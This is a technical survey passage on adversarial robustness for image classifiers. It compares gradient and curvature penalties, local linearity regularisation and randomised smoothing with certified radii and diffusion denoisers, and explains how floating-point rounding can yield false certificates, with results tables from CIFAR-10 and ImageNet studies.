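*Auto-ART* (2026) evaluates ten CIFAR-10 models from the L-infinity leaderboard and argues that testing in one norm can hide failures in another. Union accuracy is a stricter measure that counts an image as robust only if it withstands the attacks in every norm. *RAMP* (2024) reports this measure and compares several methods of training for L1, L2 and L-infinity robustness together. Some methods attack each image in all three norms and train on the worst result or on the average. Others save time by picking one norm at random,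 and another picks the most damaging direction at each step of the inner attack.

One method, E-AT, trains only on L1 and L-infinity attacks and leaves L2 out. For a linear classifier this loses little. The squared L2 norm of w is never larger than ‖w‖₁ times the largest absolute entry of w, and it follows that a linear classifier robust to both an L1 budget ε₁ and an L-infinity budget ε∞ is also robust to an L2 budget of

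√(ε₁ ε∞)

With ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the guaranteed L2 radius is 0.61, which is larger than the usual 0.5. This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, so their L2 robustness still has to be measured.

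## Training penalties that flatten the loss around each input

Adversarial training uses most of its compute on the inner attack, the search for the highest loss near each training image. An approach that needs less compute estimates that loss from the slope and curvature of the loss surface at the image, and adds the estimate to the training loss as a penalty. The penalty applies only during training, so the classifier is an ordinary network at test time.

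### From a Taylor expansion to a gradient penalty

Write g for the input gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation δ, the first-order Taylor expansion is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

As with the linear classifier, the worst perturbation of L2 length at most ε points along the gradient, so the worst loss in the ball is about

L(x) + ε‖g‖

For an attack bounded in another norm, ‖g‖ becomes the dual norm of g, which is the largest value of g·δ over perturbations δ of size 1 in that norm. The L2 norm is its own dual. The dual of L-infinity is the L1 norm, which is why ‖w‖₁ determined the damage from L-infinity attacks on the linear classifier.

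Minimising L(x) + λ‖g‖ with λ = ε approximates the min-max objective without running an attack. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved that for small budgets, training on equal parts clean and attacked loss amounts to this penalty with λ = ε/2. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed the L2 version in 1991 to improve generalisation.

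Many later versions square the norm, as *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) does. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive the square by charging the attacker for distance instead of setting a fixed budget. If a perturbation costs ‖δ‖²/(2b), the attacker's best choice is δ = bg, and the gain is

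g·δ − ‖δ‖²/(2b) = (b/2)‖g‖²

Either penalty requires a second differentiation, because it already contains a derivative with respect to the input. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network forwards and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to the input to get g, keeping a record of every operation.
3. Add λ‖g‖² to the loss.
4. Backpropagate the total to the weights, including through the operations recorded in step 2.

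Drucker and LeCun called this double backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman considered it too expensive for large networks and used a finite difference instead. With d = g/‖g‖ held fixed,

‖g‖² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)²

Training then needs only two ordinary backward passes, one to find d and one to update the weights. With a step h of 0.01, this method ran roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks.

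### Where the linear estimate fails

The next term of the expansion involves the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. If g points that way, the loss can rise by ε‖g‖ + ½νε² within the ball. With a gradient of length 0.5, a curvature of 10 and a budget of 0.5, the linear term adds 0.25 and the quadratic term adds 1.25, so removing the gradient altogether would prevent only a sixth of the rise. With the same gradient and curvature, the quadratic term is larger than the linear term at any budget above 0.1.

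Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, turned this into a bound on the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the loss has to rise by c before the label changes, and the quadratic approximation holds, that distance is at least

(‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The bound is exact when g lies along the direction of greatest curvature. For c = 0.6 it gives:

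| Gradient length | Curvature | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.20 |

At a budget of 0.5, a perfect gradient penalty would leave this image vulnerable, while a tenfold cut in curvature would protect it.

### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had noticed that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. To find out whether this causes the robustness or merely accompanies it, they penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, minimises

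L(x) + λ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z is a direction of length 1 and h a short step. The change in gradient divided by h is approximately Hz, so the penalty measures the curvature along z. Measuring it over a finite step matters for networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, u). The logits of such a network are piecewise linear, so their curvature is exactly zero at almost every point even where the function bends sharply a short distance away.

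One direction per image is enough because H has only a few large eigenvalues, and the gradient tends to point along their eigenvectors. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. For two random directions it was about 0.02. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed z from the signs of the gradient because they were testing L-infinity attacks, but they report almost identical results with the gradient itself.

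### Local linearity regularisation

CURE examines one direction and a short step, so the loss could still bend elsewhere in the ball. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation anywhere in the ball:

γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·g| subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Adding and subtracting δ·g inside L(x + δ) − L(x), then applying the triangle inequality, gives a bound for every δ in the ball:

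|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·g| + γ(ε, x)

Under L2 the right-hand side is at most ε‖g‖ + γ(ε, x). In the example above, that is 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5, exactly the rise in the loss. Unlike the Taylor estimates, the bound doesn't assume that higher-order terms are negligible. The training objective follows it closely:

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·g|

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest gap. Finding δ* takes an inner search, so this method saves compute only if a few steps are enough. A short search also makes γ an underestimate, and the bound then no longer covers the whole ball.

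### Tests under L2 attacks

Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with L2 PGD, Carlini-Wagner, the gradient-free Boundary Attack and a fourth method that does not rely on local gradients. For each image they kept the smallest successful perturbation.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean L2 distance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 0.12 | 2.1 hours |
| Squared L2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 92.0% | 0.63 | 5.2 hours |
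| Squared L2 penalty, λ = 1 | 79.7% | 0.81 | 5.1 hours |
| Adversarial, L-infinity budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 0.66 | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 0.74 | 12.1 hours |

The strong penalty gave the longest distance, but its clean accuracy was four points lower than that of the stronger adversarial training. The weak penalty was slightly worse than the weaker adversarial training on both measures. Both adversarially trained networks had been trained against a norm other than L2, which favours the penalty in this comparison. The results are good evidence that gradient penalties take little compute, but much weaker evidence that they match adversarial training under L2.

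On ImageNet, the penalty with λ = 1 raised the mean L2 distance of successful attacks from 0.55 to 1.75, still well below the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0. An attack counted as successful only if it pushed the true label out of the network's top five. The penalty also lowered clean top-5 accuracy from 93.1% to 89.7% and increased training time on four GPUs from 20 hours to 34. Finlay and Oberman lacked the resources to train an adversarially trained network for comparison.

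*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) gives a fairer comparison, which includes adversarial training with three steps of L2 PGD at a budget of 0.1. All the networks below are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and all were tested against the same L2 PGD attack. The low-curvature network combines smooth activation functions with limits on the slope of each layer.

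| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.05 | L2 budget 0.1 | L2 budget 0.2 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 60.0% | 37.6% | 16.1% | 100 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.2% | 71.9% | 61.1% | 38.1% | 270 |
| CURE | 76.5% | 71.4% | 61.3% | 39.0% | 500 |
| Low-curvature network | 77.2% | 61.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% | 160 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 77.3% | 72.7% | 63.4% | 42.7% | 350 |
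| Adversarial | 77.0% | 72.8% | 64.7% | 45.0% | 500 |

The gradient penalty trails adversarial training by 0.9 points at a perturbation budget of 0.05 and by 6.9 points at 0.2. By the Taylor argument, the gap should widen because the neglected term grows with the square of the budget. Combining the penalty with low curvature closes most of the gap. Low curvature alone adds at most about two points because it leaves the gradient as large as before.

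CURE did no better than the simpler gradient penalty, apparently because both produced similar loss surfaces. On test images, the two networks had the same mean gradient norm, and the CURE network had a higher mean Hessian norm. Srinivas and colleagues point out that part of the loss's Hessian is built from the gradients of the logits, so a gradient penalty also reduces curvature. CURE took as long per epoch as adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which studies the stability of explanations rather than labels, also finds that training with explicit curvature penalties is slow, taking about four times as long as standard training.

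The largest of these budgets is 0.2, less than half the usual 0.5 for images of this size, and the accuracies come from a single gradient attack. At larger budgets the gradient penalty would probably fall further behind.

### Tests under L-infinity attacks

The original papers on CURE and local linearity report accuracy only under L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE kept 36.3% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. With a WideResNet-28-10, the figures were 41.4% and 45.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the two methods' results as comparable, which understates the 7.4-point gap on the ResNet-18. But CURE needed only 20 epochs of fine-tuning on an existing network.

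Qin and colleagues retrained the main methods with the same architecture, WideResNet-40-8, and smooth activation function. They used two attacks on the logits, each with 20 random starts. The untargeted attack raises the logit of whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and the multi-targeted attack targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted, 8/255 | Multi-targeted, 8/255 |
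|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.3% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| Local linearity | 86.3% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training and the local linearity penalty give equal accuracy under the weaker attack, but local linearity is three points ahead under the stronger one. Qin and colleagues suspect some gradient masking in the adversarially trained network. On 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, local linearity with two inner steps had 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours with local linearity and 36 with adversarial training. At 16/255, every method they tested had accuracy below 8%.

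Removing the gradient term from the objective lowered performance by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet. The term is almost redundant in theory, however, because a small γ already limits |δ·g| for cross-entropy.

### Smooth activations at ImageNet scale

For several years the evidence suggested that a plain gradient penalty could not compete on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, traced much of the problem to ReLUs. They trained ResNet-50s with three activation functions, using an L1 gradient penalty to suit L-infinity attacks. GeLU and SiLU are smooth relatives of the ReLU. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255:

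| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so the network's input gradient also jumps. Gradient descent on the penalty is therefore not guaranteed to make progress, because it relies on the input gradient varying smoothly with the weights. Adversarial training differentiates only the loss, so the choice of activation matters far less there. The penalty can still work with ReLUs, which Finlay and Oberman used in their CIFAR-10 networks. Their finite difference may have helped, because a step of 0.01 can cross some of the jumps.

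Vision transformers already use smooth activations. Under the same attack, a Swin transformer trained with the penalty reached 51.6% robust accuracy, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher (77.8% against 77.2%), and each training batch took 63% as long. The gap in robust accuracy again widened with the budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255, although the adversarially trained network was trained only for 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not test L2 budgets, for which the natural penalty would be the L2 norm.

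*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activations with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting.

### When only the data points are flat

Training can lower a gradient penalty without moving the decision boundary. In the linear classifier used earlier, doubling the weights and the bias shrinks the loss gradient from 0.24 to 0.025 because the classifier becomes more confident, but the boundary doesn't move. Defensive distillation produced an extreme version of the same effect, and an attack on the logits reveals it in both cases.

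Curvature can also prevent an attack from finding an adversarial example. Suppose the gradient at x is zero but the curvature in one direction is 10. A one-step attack from x has no direction to follow. If the attack starts 0.01 away from x along the curved direction, the slope there is 0.1, and L2 PGD rescales the gradient to a full step outwards. Several steps with random starts will therefore often be enough. If the loss is completely flat near x and then rises sharply, the evaluator needs a gradient-free attack or examples transferred from another network.

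Local linearity regularisation itself failed in this way when its inner search was too short. With one search step and no separate gradient term, a CIFAR-10 network had 93.0% clean accuracy but only 1.6% accuracy under Qin and colleagues' multi-targeted attack at 8/255. With two steps, accuracy under the attack rose to 44.5%, while adversarial training with one or two steps gave 0%.

The published penalties mostly pass the usual checks for gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) attacked a CURE network at 8/255 and measured 35.5% accuracy under PGD, 48.0% under the gradient-free attack SPSA, and 33.5% under AutoAttack. Severe masking would have produced a much larger drop from PGD to AutoAttack. A penalty on the gradients of the logits showed no clear masking either, but at its strongest setting it left only 10.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. For the Swin transformer,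 doubling the number of gradient steps in AutoAttack changed the result by 0.02 points, and transferred adversarial examples were weaker than direct ones.

Flatness at training images carries over poorly to other points. Srinivas and colleagues found gradient norms more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, with or without a gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found almost identical gradients and curvature in their two Swin transformers at clean validation images. However, both rose faster along the path of a PGD attack in the network trained with the penalty, which probably explains much of its lower robustness. When they penalised the adversarially trained network's gradients at attacked images for one epoch, its robust accuracy reached 56.5%, but this requires the inner attack that the penalty was meant to replace.

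Robustness guarantees require a curvature bound that holds at every input, and a penalty measured at training images does not provide one. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives such bounds and uses them to compute L2 certificates. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes penalising a global curvature bound during training.

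## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. Unlike a training penalty, this limits how quickly the output can change around every input, for any network. The random image transformations of 2018 also relied on noise, and an adaptive attack reduced their accuracy to zero. Randomised smoothing, however, has a proof that no perturbation below a certain L2 length can change the most common label.

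Two earlier groups had proved guarantees of this kind, but with smaller radii than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the largest radius provable from the vote shares alone.

### The certified radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry of the image. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of x:

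g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c)

Write pA for the probability of that class and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Let Φ(u) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of that function. Then g gives the same label to x + δ for every perturbation δ with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The theorem holds for any f. When pB = 1 − pA, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), because Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) = −Φ⁻¹(pA).

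Suppose σ is 0.25 and at least 99% of noisy copies get the same label. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the certified radius is at least 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, a little more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

| pA | Radius in units of σ | Radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.77 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 0.93 |

The noise has a much larger L2 norm than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical norm of 13.9, which is 24 times the certified radius of 0.58. But the noise is spread over 3,072 dimensions, and its standard deviation in any one direction is only 0.25. A perturbation of length 0.58 therefore shifts the distribution of noisy copies by more than two standard deviations in the direction of the perturbation.

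### Why the worst case is a half-space

We consider two classes and a fixed perturbation δ. We know only that f assigns class A to a share pA of the noisy copies of x. We want to find the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ that f could assign to class A.

The most damaging f gives label A to points that are common among copies of x but rare among copies of x + δ. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities at a point z is

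exp(a δ·z + b)

where a is positive and neither a nor b depends on z. The ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it. The worst f therefore labels everything up to some flat boundary as A and everything beyond it as the other class. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best way to tell which of two distributions produced a sample.

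For class A to have a share pA around x, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x in the direction of δ. Moving to x + δ uses up ‖δ‖ of that distance, so class A's share becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA). Just beyond that radius, the half-space classifier changes its label, so no larger radius is valid for every f with the same pA.

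For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), the boundary was 0.6 from x. With σ = 0.5, the share of noisy copies on the correct side is Φ(1.2), or 88.5%, and the formula gives 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Neural networks can be more robust than the formula indicates. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed label is the same for every input, even though the certified radius at one point can be made arbitrarily small.

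*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman et al., 2019) gives a shorter proof. For each class, Φ⁻¹ of its vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The gap between the top two classes on this scale can therefore close by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the gap by that rate gives R.

Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm because it is the same in every direction, so only the length of δ affects the bound. If we know only pA and pB, the perturbations we can rule out as adversarial form exactly an L2 ball.

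The formula for the certified radius doesn't contain the number of pixels, but larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier for small images can therefore handle images of twice the width and height at twice the σ by averaging them first, which doubles its certified radius.

### Sampling, confidence and abstention

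Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that is too high with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

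About 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must get the candidate label for the bound to reach 0.99, which gives the radius of 0.58 in the example.

Step 4 assigns all the remaining probability to one rival class. This is simple, but it wastes information when the other votes are spread over several classes. If pA is 0.45 and no other class exceeds 0.05, the procedure abstains, whereas the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.76σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) develops tighter confidence intervals to make more use of this formula.

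Sampling also limits the radius. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 copies. The largest possible radius is then 3.81σ, even for a base classifier that gives every image in existence the same label. More sampling helps very little:

| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

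With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.95, so certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 is zero however good the network is. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which makes images harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, the network that Cohen and colleagues trained at σ = 0.25 had 77% clean accuracy and 42% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 47%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 22%.

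### Training with noise and with SmoothAdv

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier is accurate on noisy images. Ordinary training doesn't include such images, so researchers usually add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, with the same σ as at test time.

Salman and colleagues combined this with adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base network. If F_y(x) is the probability that the network assigns to the true class y, the attacker looks for the δ within an L2 budget that maximises

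−log E[F_y(x + δ + ε)]

As in EOT, the attacker estimates the average from several random draws, but has to take the logarithm after averaging. An earlier attack averaged the losses of the individual noisy copies and was not effective.

Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.001 on one noisy copy and 0.9 on another, while a second perturbation gives it 0.4 on both. The first has the higher average loss, 3.5 against 0.9, because its loss on one copy is very large. But its average probability is 0.45, compared with 0.40 for the second, so the second does more harm to the smoothed classifier.

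Training then works as follows:

1. Draw between one and eight noise vectors for each image.
2. Run 2 to 10 steps of PGD or DDN on the objective above, using the same noise vectors throughout.
3. Add those noise vectors to the perturbed image and train the network on the results.

Ordinary adversarial training of the base network worked less well than SmoothAdv because it makes the network robust at single points, whereas the certificate depends on the vote over many noisy copies of the input. The guarantee still comes from the sampling procedure, but networks trained with SmoothAdv get larger certified radii from it.

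Many papers report the average certified radius over the test set, which can overstate progress in training methods. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this average can be arbitrarily large for a trivial classifier. It is also more sensitive to gains on easy images. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to an image's radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, which turns an abstention into a certificate, adds only 0.25σ. Sun, Mao and colleagues found that existing training methods consistently made hard images less robust, and they reached the best average radius on CIFAR-10 with strategies that included discarding hard images during training. Certified accuracy at a stated radius avoids this problem.

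### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

Another way to handle noisy images is to clean them first. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) places a custom-trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The two together count as the base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged. The classifier needs no retraining and can be a commercial service that returns only labels. The certificates were weaker than those from networks trained on noise, particularly when the denoiser was trained without access to the classifier's weights.

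Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. Such a model learns to recover a clean image x from

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

where α_t falls as the step number t rises, so later steps contain more noise. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two have to be matched:

1. Add noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
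2. Find the step t at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ², and multiply the noisy image by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary pretrained network.

Diffusion models normally generate images over many steps, adding fresh noise at each one. For smoothing, a single step gave better accuracy. Repeated steps produce sharper pictures but add details that were not in the original, which the classifier may then recognise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise finds on ImageNet that extra steps with fresh noise add variance and lower clean accuracy. A deterministic sampler avoids the added noise. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but required 35 evaluations of the diffusion model instead of one.

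Diffusion models outperform custom denoisers partly because they are trained on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 diffusion model only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise levels. They then used each model to denoise images with noise of σ = 0.5. A pretrained transformer correctly classified 60.1% of the images denoised by the first model and 72.3% of those denoised by the second.

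Denoised images still differ slightly from the photographs the classifier was trained on. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images reduces the mismatch, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) presents a training method for the same problem.

### Certified accuracy by radius

The tables show certified accuracy under L2. The noise-training and SmoothAdv results use a failure probability of 0.001 per image. Each entry uses the best σ for that radius, so a row usually combines results from several networks.

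| CIFAR-10 base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| SmoothAdv with 500,000 extra unlabelled images | 80% | 63% | 52% | 40% |
| Custom denoiser | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

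| ImageNet base classifier | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 49% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv | 56% | 38% | 28% | 20% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The ImageNet figures come from samples of 500 or 1,000 images, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

Diffusion denoising helps most at small radii. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 15 points higher than SmoothAdv's, and clean accuracy rose from 65% to 82.8%. Some of that gain comes from a far stronger classifier, pretrained on more data. At a radius of 3.0, its certified accuracy was lower than SmoothAdv's and lower still than that of a 2021 ensemble method, which reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model begins to generate content that was not in the original image.

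In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to give similar internal representations to neighbouring points on a diffusion model's path from noise to image, then fine-tuned it on class labels. One pass through this network replaces the separate denoising and classification steps. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was higher than that of a diffusion denoiser followed by a classifier at every radius, by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at the larger radii, with about 85 times less computation. Accuracy was still rising with network size and batch size, so larger versions may do better.

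Other recent work tries to avoid using a single σ for all images. Letting σ vary freely would break the proof, because an attacker could move the image to a point where σ is different. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region, and uses this result to perform well at both small and large radii. At most radii, it beats earlier methods that use input-dependent noise.

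*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) estimates the effect of the noise with a formula based on a locally linear approximation of the network, to speed up certification. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times faster certification. Its comparison with Laplace and uniform noise uses L1 radii, so those results are not directly comparable to the L2 results above.

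### What an adaptive attacker can still do

The proof covers every perturbation within a valid radius, including those that no known attack would find, so knowing how smoothing works does not help an attacker change g's label there. An attacker can still use a perturbation larger than the radius, or target images that have no certificate.

The deployed classifier is also only an estimate of g. To make a prediction with less compute, Cohen and colleagues take a smaller vote and abstain if the top class does not win clearly. They point out that an attacker can force an abstention by finding a perturbation within the certified radius that brings the vote close to even.

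In the example with σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, the worst-case share of the correct class is 52% at a distance of 0.57, just inside the certified radius of 0.58. With 100 votes and a failure probability of 0.001, the classifier needs a split of at least 67 to 33 to answer, so it would almost always abstain. At a distance of 0.37, the worst-case share is 80% and it would almost always answer. If an abstention counts as a failure, the useful radius with 100 votes is closer to 0.37 than to 0.58. More votes bring it nearer to the certified value.

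The noise level that gives the best certificates may not be the best choice against practical attacks. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested smoothing against black-box attacks and found that the settings that give high certified robustness differ greatly from those that stop the attacks while preserving accuracy.

A certificate can also fail because its theorem is wrong. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examines AuditVotes, a method that filters noisy copies before counting the votes. The published theorem calculates the Gaussian radius from the label probabilities among copies that pass the filter, but its proof concerns the joint probability that a copy passes and gets a given label. Suppose 60% of copies pass and 95% of those get the right label. At σ = 0.25, the theorem's probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a radius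 of 0.41, while the joint probabilities of 0.57 and 0.03 give only 0.26. The proof therefore does not rule out adversarial perturbations with L2 norms between 0.26 and 0.41, so an attacker would have reason to search that range.

### Breaking certificates with rounding errors

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can produce false certificates.

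Their simplest example has a single input between 0 and 1. The base classifier stores a = 210/255, about 0.82. Given an input x, it subtracts a, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly x. In exact arithmetic, the result would always equal x. On a computer, it almost always does if x came from adding noise to a, because rounding has already removed the digits that subtracting and re-adding a would lose. If x came from adding noise to 0, it usually still has some of those digits, and the result equals x only 46% of the time.

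With σ = 0.5, the base classifier assigns class 1 to all 100,000 sampled noisy copies of the input *a*. The sampling procedure then certifies a radius of 1.26 around *a*, or 1.9 with the usual confidence bound. But the smoothed classifier assigns class 0 to the input 0, which is within both radii at a distance of 0.82 from *a*.

Voráček and Hein extended the trick to CIFAR-10 by requiring all 3,072 entries to pass the test. With σ = 1, the certified radius around the stored image is 3.81, the largest possible with 100,000 draws. Raising 512 random entries by 1/255, a perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.09, cuts the share of votes for class 1 from nearly 100% to 20% or less. They also constructed a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that has a certified radius of 3 on all of the first 1,000 test images, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Ordinary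 linear layers and ReLUs are enough to build such classifiers.

Rounding can make the certified radius more than slightly inaccurate, because the proof relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images overlapping heavily. After rounding, a noisy value of one entry might have up to a 99% chance of also being reachable from the other image's entry. If that holds for half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 entries, the chance that a whole noisy copy is reachable from both images is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million. The vote around one image then carries almost no information about the vote around the other.

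This attack needs a dishonest developer, because the base classifier must be built to produce false certificates. Voráček and Hein give the example of a company that knows the test set and wants to deceive a regulator. On the ordinary networks they tested, they found no substantial difference between the standard certificates and sound ones.

Their repair avoids adding noise in floating-point arithmetic at all. Image files already use whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the noisy image can use whole numbers too:

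1. Compute the probability of each possible noisy value with high-precision arithmetic.
2. Draw a uniform random 64-bit integer for each entry and use these probabilities to turn it into whole-number noise.
3. Add the noise using integer arithmetic, limit the result to a fixed range, and pass it to the network.

This is equivalent to adding exact Gaussian noise and then rounding, with the rounding treated as part of the base classifier. The original theorem therefore applies, provided the random bits are fair. In the one-dimensional example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which is below the distance of 0.82.

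The repair reduces accuracy very little, and it adds little time when all images share the same noise draws. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without it. The repair increased the time to certify an image from 9.82 seconds to 9.87 seconds with shared draws, and to 31.7 seconds with new draws for each image.

Rounding also affects other certificates. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) finds adversarial examples just inside the supposedly exact radii certified for linear classifiers, and just inside those certified for a network by a prominent verification program. It fixes the problem with interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower limits on every rounded result. These attacks work on honestly trained models, but they exploit tiny errors at the edge of the radius, whereas in the smoothing example the certificate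 fails far inside it.

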